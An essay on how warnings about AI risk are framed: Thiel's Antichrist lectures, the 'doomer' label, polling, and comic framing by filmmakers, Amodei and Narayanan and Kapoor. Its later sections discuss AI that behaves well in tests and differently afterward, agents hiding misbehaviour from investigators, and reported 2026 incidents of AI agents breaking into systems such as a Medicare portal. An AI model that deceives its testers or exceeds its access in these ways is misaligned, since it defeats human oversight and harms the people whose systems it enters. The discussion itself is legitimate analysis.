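Blame is clearest for direct calls for violence. Tan says that a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, speaking on camera, urged people to go to AI laboratories around the country and "burn them down". If Tan quotes the speaker fairly, that person bears far more responsibility than someone who estimates the probability of extinction, even if Moreno-Gama never heard the remark. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blames a wider group. She grants that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organization, has never advocated violence, but argues that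 apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" anyway. That makes it foreseeable that someone in a huge audience might attack, so speakers have a duty to take care. Neglecting that duty is a much weaker charge than incitement.

Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on risks from AI, accepts roughly this duty. In an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

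PauseAI and Stop AI say they help by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. Platformer makes a related argument about OpenAI, which asks people to trust democracy while lobbying against laws that would regulate the company. If people become violent when politics seems closed to them, companies that shut them out also share the duty to prevent violence. Nobody has tested this explanation on opponents of AI, and Kirchner allegedly turned violent despite having helped found a protest group.

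### Softening a true warning

Some critics think the warnings should stop. Mowshowitz quotes one, Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence. Following this rule would mean withholding the warning even if it were true. A health department that finds lead in a town's water has to publish the level, even though somebody might then threaten the head of the water company. It can avoid calling him a poisoner and ask the police to protect him.

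Mowshowitz draws the line in about the same place. He argues that people who believe building superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But he thinks they should not call developers "evil" or "mass murderers", even if they believe the words are accurate. This closely follows Burke's distinction, since speakers can still warn of catastrophe without casting developers as villains.

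Abrams's advice to rely on facts instead of fear is harder to follow, because facts can be frightening. Her examples of apocalyptic language include Altman's remark to the Senate that if AI goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", and Anthropic's call for slower development so that humans do not lose control. Both points would be hard to put more mildly. If those sentences are too dangerous, AI leaders have little room for the openness about risk that she also calls "absolutely necessary".

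Mowshowitz's rule, like Burke's comic frame, can seem to excuse managers who knowingly lied about a danger. A speaker who follows the rule could still describe the lie, name the people who told it and demand that they stand trial.

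## Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures and the charge of doomerism

After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, some officials and investors said that the people warning about AI were themselves the danger. Peter Thiel had made a much broader version of this charge seven months earlier, in four lectures in San Francisco that began on September 15, 2025. Thiel is a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and helped finance JD Vance's Senate campaign. He argued in the lectures that fear of catastrophe could bring the Antichrist to power. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before Christ returns.

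The ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, hosted the talks. According to Arc Magazine, tickets cost $200 and the organizers banned phones and streaming. Recordings leaked anyway, and two of the fullest accounts come from writers with opposite sympathies. *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, found much to like. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* comes from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to him. Both quote some of the same passages in the same words, so the quotations are probably accurate, though each writer chose a few minutes out of many hours.

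### A Luddite who promises safety

Thiel said that a few centuries ago the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist like Dr. Strangelove, but that in this century he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Gizmodo, he then said, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he had once funded. In the second lecture he called them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they argue for a world government to stop science. He did not say who the Antichrist was.

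Thiel's reasoning is easier to follow in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things. They argue that physicists gave people the means to end the world when they built the atomic bomb, and that frightened people then looked for a means to end science. A 1946 film, *One World or None?*, presented viewers with a choice between worldwide control of atomic energy and death. Thiel and Wolfe find the same choice in the comic *Watchmen*, where a billionaire fakes an alien invasion, killing millions, so that the United States and the Soviet Union will form a world government. They write that this character knows that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future".

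A government able to stop dangerous research in every country could also rule every country, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. In the lectures, Thiel compared such a government to Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state, and said the Antichrist would ride it to take over the world. On this argument, a warning about AI can be dangerous even if it is true, because it makes people more willing to accept such a government, and the danger grows as the warning persuades more people.

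Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to watch the most powerful chips everywhere, and the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* leaves a very small group in control of superintelligence. It is reasonable to ask who would control the inspectors. But the history of the atomic bomb doesn't give much support to Thiel's fear that dread of catastrophe will lead to world government. People were terrified for decades, yet since 1946 the world has had neither a nuclear war nor a world government. States instead signed limited treaties on testing and the spread of weapons. Thiel and Wolfe say that a Christian asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon should answer "Neither", and so far the world has avoided both, partly because of agreements of the kind Thiel distrusts.

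### The three topics in the lectures

Thiel refers to scripture throughout his lectures, so they are apocalyptic even by Ben Jones's strict rule. He also covers all three of O'Leary's topics at length.

Thiel finds evil in a system as well as in a person. In the third lecture he described an "Antichrist-like system" of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and linked this to the mark of the beast in Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it.

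The lectures meet only part of Burke's test for a scapegoat. Thiel names culprits, but he doesn't put all the guilt on them, since he admits that the system he condemns "partially co-opted" PayPal and Palantir. He also doesn't say that getting rid of Thunberg or Yudkowsky would cure anything. Lichtenberg reads the legionnaires as naive people who serve an evil they don't recognize, which is closer to Burke's mistaken person than to his villain. Still, calling someone a soldier of the Antichrist makes it hard to treat her as honestly mistaken about AI policy.

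Thiel is vague about when the Antichrist will come. He expects him this century, and reasons that one man must be young and act quickly to conquer the world in a single lifetime. Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33, so Thiel argues that the Antichrist should succeed by about that age. But he adds that "maybe in our gerontocracy, 66 is the new 33", and that higher limit rules out almost nobody. This makes his forecast hard to test, like Lindsey's generation of about 40 years and unlike Miller's prediction of a specific year.

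Thiel's signs of the Antichrist are just as flexible, and it is hard to think of a public conversation that would count against him. He told the audience that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon, so every warning about AI counts as a sign. In a later essay he wrote that hardly anyone now talks about the Antichrist, and that earlier Christians would have taken this silence as a sign too.

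Thiel leaves the ending fairly open. He uses the *katechon*, an unexplained force in one of Paul's letters that holds back the Antichrist, and says the United States is the natural candidate for both the *katechon* and the Antichrist. He told listeners that they had choices to make but, as Reason reports, refused to give them a formula. The one practical lesson most listeners could take away is to oppose worldwide regulation.

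Thiel relies first on scripture for authority. He cited Matthew 24:6 for the claim about Armageddon and 1 Thessalonians 5:3 for the claim that the Antichrist will promise "peace and safety". Anyone with a Bible can check these verses, as Miller's readers checked his dates. Neither verse mentions the Antichrist. The first tells the disciples that they will hear of wars and should not be troubled, and the second says that sudden destruction will come when people say "peace and safety". Yudkowsky also appealed to religious authority in his reply to the lectures, telling *The Washington Post* that, as he understood it, authorities in several denominations thought Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

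Thiel's other source of authority is his reputation. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, the investor Lonsdale concedes that readers could be forgiven for ignoring a random person, or even an average venture capitalist, who took up this subject. He asks them to listen to Thiel because he has known him for almost 25 years and ranks him among the leading thinkers of the age. Authority of this kind is close to what Weber called charisma. Thiel's success in picking companies is some evidence that he has good judgment about technology, but very little evidence that he interprets Paul's letters correctly.

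### From naive to cynical

In 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville, and his list of opponents grew. The Rome series met so much resistance that Catholic universities first associated with it later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that on June 30 Thiel said Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation.

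By the fall, Thiel was accusing people of bad faith. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings that Politico obtained of two of his Nashville lectures. Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope knew AI was unpopular and wanted to "leverage that to boost their own popularity". He said the pope needed a popular cause to distract people from the church's sexual abuse scandals. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI. In Burke's terms, Thiel had moved from portraying his opponents as mistaken toward portraying them as vicious, though he may have held both views all along. The four Nashville evenings lasted about six hours, and Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that the Antichrist never appeared in them.

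The theory predicted that opponents would answer warnings by predicting catastrophes of their own, and Thiel's lectures are the clearest example in the AI debate, though they don't show that the warnings provoked him. Lichtenberg traces Thiel's case against regulation back 30 years. Thiel was also already discussing ancient prophecies and modern technology in The Singju Post's *Part II* (2024), a transcript of an interview that came out nine months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He seems to have found a new, much more frightening argument for a position he already held.

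Thiel doesn't speak for the industry either. In September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development. So the heads of three companies building advanced AI were asking for what Thiel regards as a step toward the Antichrist.

### What "doomer" does

Few people in politics accuse their opponents of serving the Antichrist, but some call them "doomers". Sriram Krishnan used the word after the attack on Altman's home, and Garry Tan put "AI Doomerism" in the title of his essay about it. Journalists use the word too, as when Gizmodo introduced Yudkowsky as a prominent AI "doomer".

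"Doomer" describes a temperament, so a speaker can use the word without saying which claim is wrong. It covers both someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance at more than 10 percent and works at an AI company. An argument against the first person's view may not apply to the second's. The word also suggests resignation, but many of the people it describes are campaigning for a treaty or a pause because they think governments can still prevent the catastrophe. In O'Leary's terms, the label recasts a comic argument as a tragic one, which a critic can then dismiss as fatalism.

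Several sides in the debate use name-calling. Some people call the optimists "boomers". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen often dismisses critics of technology as "Luddites" or "communists". Using either of these two labels counters a warning by discrediting the person who gives it, as the theory predicted.

### Three futures, each with one way out

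Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev studied how rival camps make the future of AI seem inevitable, using one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, wrote *The Problem* (2025) on extinction. Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The third text was the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose members study present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, including what future it describes, who wins and loses, and how much power people have to change the outcome.

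They conclude that all three texts are deterministic. MIRI treats extinction as virtually certain unless governments quickly build an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects markets and technology to produce abundance unless regulators and pessimists interfere. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless the communities it affects take part in the research and can refuse harmful systems. They argue that each text places humanity at a critical juncture where everything depends on the intervention it recommends.

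"Deterministic" seems too strong for conditional predictions like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The label fits DAIR worst, since its researchers insist that people can reshape a technology or decline to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text per camp, and people who sign manifestos tend to hold less stark views than the text expresses.

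Their finding about remedies is more useful. If there is only one way to avoid disaster, anyone who blocks it endangers everybody, whatever that person intends. MIRI's supporters and Andreessen can see each other this way. Thiel draws the conclusion most openly, but any camp could reach it without mentioning the Bible. This would help explain why the camps are so hostile to one another even when nobody has called anybody evil.

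### What the camps disagree about

Polarization can mean hostility between organized camps, or a partisan division in which ordinary Democrats and Republicans come to hold opposed views. People can also disagree about what is true or what will happen without hating each other or splitting by party. A loud quarrel among investors and researchers is evidence only of hostility between camps.

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI. They used several AI models to break guests' arguments about AI into premises, drawing on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. On extinction, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker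 and looked for points where the two could not both be right. They counted a point as a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes ("this would lead to that") | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

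Definitions make up the rest. The speakers discussed current facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as that share of the discussion would suggest. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be controlled. LeCun thinks the risks are manageable because he expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that nobody would get a second chance after a failure on this scale. Evidence could in principle change either man's mind about whether safety measures will keep up. It is harder to see what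 could show, before it is too late, whether there would be a second chance.

Guests on a friendly three-hour podcast may hide contempt that they would show on social media, and they are not a representative sample of either camp. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months gives the result some independent support. It also found that the experts differed mainly over causes and forecasts, though they hardly moved toward agreement.

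Koçak and colleagues warn that such disagreements may become conflicts of identity and value. Thiel's lectures show how that could happen. Whether an AI treaty would lead to tyranny is a causal question that people could study by looking at earlier treaties. Calling the treaty's supporters legionnaires of the Antichrist turns it into a question of whose side you are on. Lichtenberg's main complaint is that nobody can discuss a particular regulation in good faith on those terms.

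### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree about whether to slow AI down, which suggests that the leaders' hostility has not spread to the public along party lines. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. YouGov (2026) had found much the same in late spring. A Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, with majorities in every group, though Democrats were more cautious than Republicans.

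Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reported that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Support that broad leaves little room for a party split. If Republicans were 30 percent of the people polled and all of the 14 percent who did not support standards were Republicans, slightly more than half of Republicans would still have supported them. The same poll found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which leaves room for a large party gap. Under the same assumptions, as few as one Republican in ten could have been concerned.

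Other polls show that there is a gap in how worried people are.

| YouGov question, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (May 29–June 1) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (September 18–21) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The second row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties are 5 points apart on speed and 24 points apart on whether the risks are very serious. Both results can be right, because a Republican who thinks the risks are only somewhat serious may still want companies to slow down.

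The gap over extinction is new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. This is polarization, but it doesn't look like backlash. If the warnings had turned conservatives against the idea, their concern should have fallen, but it barely changed. The warnings may have alarmed some conservatives while attacks on "doomers" reassured about as many others, which wouldn't be visible in the totals.

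The leaders' hostility has not produced a party split over whether to slow AI down or set safety standards, but liberals and conservatives have begun to differ in how much they fear it. The theory may have been right about elites but premature about everyone else. However, several other things could have kept the parties in agreement on policy.

Most people have probably never heard Thiel lecture, since he speaks to small paying audiences behind closed doors. Voters may also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs, schools or a nearby data center, and people in both parties share these worries. It is also easy to tell a pollster that you favor safety standards, because you can do so without giving anything up. The Fox News poll found much less agreement about who should regulate AI. Voters split between the technology industry itself (28 percent), state governments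 (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent).

Voters also often take their views on new subjects from their party, and until recently neither party had a clear position on AI. Krishnan has attacked the "doomers" from the Republican White House, while many Republican voters want AI to slow down. In September 2026, Obama was still urging Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI, and he wanted 2028 presidential candidates to make it a central issue. There are signs that this is changing. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, and that independents sided with the Democrats on the issue.

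Liberals' growing fear also has competing explanations. Executives gave many of the best-known warnings, and message tests suggest that such warnings move liberals more than conservatives. Liberals may also distrust AI because they associate it with a Republican administration and billionaires who support it. Polls that asked the same people the same questions before and after their party took a position could help distinguish between these explanations.

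## Attempts to warn about AI in a comic frame

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that three rival camps each describe a future with only one way out, so anyone who blocks it looks like a threat to everybody. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously have tried to warn about them by instead describing developers, politicians and the public as making mistakes they can still correct, which is roughly Burke's comic frame. A documentary film, an essay by the head of Anthropic and an essay by two computer scientists all do this, but they give their audiences very different things to do.

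### A worried father with a camera

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. His many interviewees include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Common Sense Media, the first people he interviews tell him that a superintelligent AI will have no use for people and that extinction will soon follow. Others promise a utopia. The reviewer for Book and Film Globe wrote that nobody knows which it will be, "but everyone is convinced they're right". De Facto Film Reviews (2026) explains that the title's last word merges "apocalypse" and "optimism".

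Roher makes a good comic hero in Burke's sense because he starts out ignorant and tries to learn. According to the Apple TV synopsis, the film shows what is at stake "if we get it wrong", which presents a catastrophe as a shared error. The trailer is much bleaker. Abrams quotes a speaker in it who knows AI risk researchers who don't expect their children to reach high school. The distributor evidently thought fear would sell tickets, even though the film ends more hopefully.

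Midway through *The AI Doc*, Altman says, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the audience's response as half laugh and half gasp. Altman's decision to have a child, like the climate scientists' decision not to, is evidence of sincerity but doesn't show that he is right.

Reviewers mostly liked the film but learned little from it about what to do. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, concluded that people need to talk about AI more often. Shave, in his review *The AI Doc*, called the film "a highly animated, anxious shrug". In the climate experiments, the most effective message described a campaign that had already succeeded, which is more specific than a general call to talk about AI.

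Some viewers also supplied their own villains. Reed (2026), in *SXSW Review*, thought it highly likely that AI would end humanity and complained that this had not stopped "our tech overlords". Fox News, whose audience leans conservative, praised the film as a "reality check". The reviewer at Nonfics thought the film wasn't really about AI, because the same structure would suit a documentary about any worrying issue. If so, viewers have reason to be careful about the hope they leave with, since a structure that fits every issue can't show which dangers people will overcome.

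### Amodei's plea against "doomerism"

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay, the day before the film's premiere. The title comes from another film, *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own "technological adolescence". The image suits a comic frame because it implies recklessness, which most teenagers outgrow, rather than wickedness.

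He asks readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. In his account, some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024. They borrowed their language from religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. This led to a backlash and cultural polarization, and by 2025 politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer than before.

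This is close to what Burke's theory would predict, but YouGov found liberals and conservatives about equally worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity, so the public had not polarized along political lines. Amodei may have been thinking of politicians and people in the industry. He also calls belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, yet Yudkowsky thinks doom very likely and campaigns for a treaty to prevent it.

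Besides softening the language, Amodei attacks an argument that the catastrophe is fated. According to that argument, developers train an AI on many tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from people. Amodei objects that this is a loose argument about incentives mistaken for a proof. It assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas his company's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

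Amodei then gives a more modest argument for worry. AI models already develop strange behaviors that nobody intended. As models become more capable, some of those behaviors will be persistent and some will be destructive. For example, an AI might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. Amodei thinks people can see a real risk without knowing exactly how it would unfold, and he believes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

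The only thing he treats as fated is the arrival of powerful AI, which he calls a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". But a company can decline to train a model in a way that a teenager can't decline to grow up. Under this metaphor, readers can influence how the transition turns out but not whether it happens.

Amodei asks only that companies take voluntary precautions and governments pass simple rules, with stronger rules to follow if stronger evidence of danger appears. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings. Abrams, who wants less apocalyptic talk from AI leaders, approvingly quoted the essay's call for sober, fact-based discussion.

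Other readers were less impressed. A writer at Quartz described a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Mowshowitz has a point, since Amodei is much less forgiving toward the people who raised the alarm in 2023 than toward the people racing to build AI, whom he treats as immature members of an immature species.

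By September, Amodei sounded more alarmed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Amodei called on companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with his January position that stronger evidence would justify stronger action, because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer.

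### A technology like electricity

In April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They reject the idea that AI determines its own future. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. They offer the phrase as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

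Their prediction depends on separating AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. A laboratory can invent a better method in months, but a hospital may need years to change how it works. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which leaves time to notice and fix problems. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent.

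Narayanan and Kapoor predict no final catastrophe, so their argument doesn't meet the definition of apocalyptic. They expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused in capitalist societies, such as inequality. In their view, institutions have most of the power to change things, and governments should reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They also argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

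That "if" needs a probability, and they chose not to give one. If a government restricts AI severely and AI turns out to be normal, people lose some of the benefits, and a few companies may gain too much power. If the government does nothing drastic and AI turns out to be abnormal, people could lose everything. Someone who thinks the second case has a one percent chance could reasonably choose a different policy from someone who puts it at one in a million.

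A legal scholar writing at Jotwell admired the label "normal technology" and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Readers did misinterpret it, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, treated the word as a rhetorical move and refused to accept it in the talk *Refusing “Normal Technology”* (2026). A calm label can influence an audience as much as a frightening one, since people seldom feel urgency about what is normal.

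In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. METR's report of a speed-up at Anthropic makes such a break harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor take the possibility seriously but doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), co-written by Rishi Bommasani, argues that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of expecting superintelligence to overcome every obstacle that normally slows a technology down. This fairly describes what both groups think would happen after someone builds a superintelligence. But critics who want a halt believe people can decide whether anyone builds it, and Amodei's use of "inevitable" leaves less room for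 that decision.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They also credit AI safety campaigners with keeping pressure on companies. Burke thought critics should expect to be mistaken themselves, and few people in this debate have named their own errors so specifically.

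### Pinker on safety and doom

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker tries to separate sensible worries about AI from the rest in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on November 23. According to the subtitle, he explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Pinker (2019) took much the same view in a reply to critics, accusing people who spread fear of AI of imagining a powerful machine without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. He wrote that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

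On this view, AI safety is the ordinary work of making a product less dangerous, and AI doom is the forecast that this work will fail once and for all. The safeguards Pinker proposes include making companies pay for the harm they cause. He thinks predicting doom may itself do harm. In an earlier essay on the "drumbeat of doom", he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century also agreed that, given this outlook, people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey shows that the two attitudes often occur together, but not that either causes the other. Looking after loved ones might well include joining a campaign.

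The November essay came out of a quarrel with Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. In September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called most doom scenarios "preposterous" but said he immensely admired Alexander. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker had repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2023, for instance, Pinker had doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander argued that each generation of models had been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability.

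Alexander and Pinker come close to the small society of equals that Meredith thought comedy needed. They joked about duels and answered each other's arguments at length, but neither gave up his main claim. Robbins (2026) pointed out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, that both men thought AI was dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it. Their agreement has limits, though, because by the same account Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

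Pinker's distinction is useful to anyone who wants to work on AI safety without believing that extinction is likely. But it describes the two sides badly, because many people who work on safety, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, fear doom too. It also assumes that companies will fit the safety guard, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that this assumption had misled them. People who fear superintelligence doubt that they would get a second try, whereas a designer can improve a food processor after somebody cuts a finger.

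### If the first failure is the last

The comic frame assumes that people survive their errors and learn from them. Yudkowsky and others argue that this assumption fails for superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually correct a mistake after they see the damage it does.
2. They can do this only if they survive and still have the power to act.
3. A superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend could kill them or take that power away.
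4. Its makers might not discover those goals beforehand, because it could behave well in tests and differently afterward.
5. The first failure of this kind may therefore be the last.

If this is right, the theory's advice could be dangerous, because telling an audience that people learn from their mistakes may encourage them to wait for a mistake. A speaker in the trailer for *The AI Doc* contradicts the comic frame by calling this the "last mistake" that humanity will get to make.

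Even Amodei, who rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, writes that a dangerous problem could arise in training and not appear in tests or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. This is a problem for his own plan to begin with limited rules and strengthen them as evidence accumulates, since the plan works only if the evidence is found before a catastrophe happens.

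Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to become dangerous gradually, with small failures coming well before large ones. They think the summer of 2026 supports this view, because the public learned about misbehaving agents while those agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Amodei also expects destructive behavior to threaten individuals before it threatens humanity.

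These incidents are evidence against the idea that the first warning will be the catastrophe itself. But people only learn about the failures they catch. If one generation of agents misbehaves 100 times and hides 10 cases, investigators find 90. If the next generation misbehaves 200 times and hides 160 cases, investigators find only 40. Reported incidents have fallen by more than half, even though misbehavior has doubled. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to get better at reasoning covertly, so a decline in reported incidents would be good news only if investigators had an independent way to know how many they were missing.

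A second reply is that institutions can learn from a disaster that nearly happened, as airlines do when they investigate near collisions. To do the same for AI, people have to agree on what nearly happened, and so far they don't. Many safety researchers saw the summer's incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents improve, while many security specialists saw them as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) goes further, arguing that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows the danger to be mundane, and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse.

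Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of each diagnosis. They believe that existing methods of control would have prevented the best-known attack, and that more capable agents will require better methods. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies organize safety work. They describe the public reaction as fierce, but don't yet know whether it will change how companies behave. The companies' earlier neglect of known precautions is a reason to doubt that it will, since an institution can understand a lesson and still not act on it. Liability can compensate for harms such as a stolen database, but not for extinction, because nobody could collect the damages.

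The third reply concedes more to Yudkowsky and holds up better. Burke's comic frame requires an error that people can correct, but they don't have to learn about it from a disaster. The nuclear powers, for instance, didn't need to fight a nuclear war with each other before trying to prevent one. A speaker can therefore use the comic frame for the period before anyone builds a superintelligence, even if nothing would help afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares's own book follows this pattern.

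This reply has two drawbacks. Without a disaster to point to, a speaker has to persuade people by argument and authority, which is much harder. Nobody knows, either, when the period for correction will end or whether anyone will notice when it does, and in *AI 2027* hardly anyone notices. A speaker who wants the audience to act in time will be tempted to name a year and risk being wrong, as Miller's followers were.

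So speakers can still use the comic frame to say that developers are mistaken and can stop. To meet the objection, they should drop the frame's usual reassurance that everyone will get to learn from the mistake if developers continue.

### Whether the frame excuses the builders

People who build AI have a reason to prefer a story without villains. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Ball calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. If they are right, executives can use the comic frame to admit that AI is dangerous while avoiding blame and staying in charge of the response.

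In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander answers the charge that AI executives invented the danger to raise their share prices. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Both points make the charge unlikely to be true.

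But the second point makes the comic frame harder to apply to them. Someone who builds a dangerous machine because he has never thought about the danger is plainly mistaken, but someone who warned about it for years before building it knew what he was risking. He may still be mistaken, for instance in thinking that a rival would do it worse.

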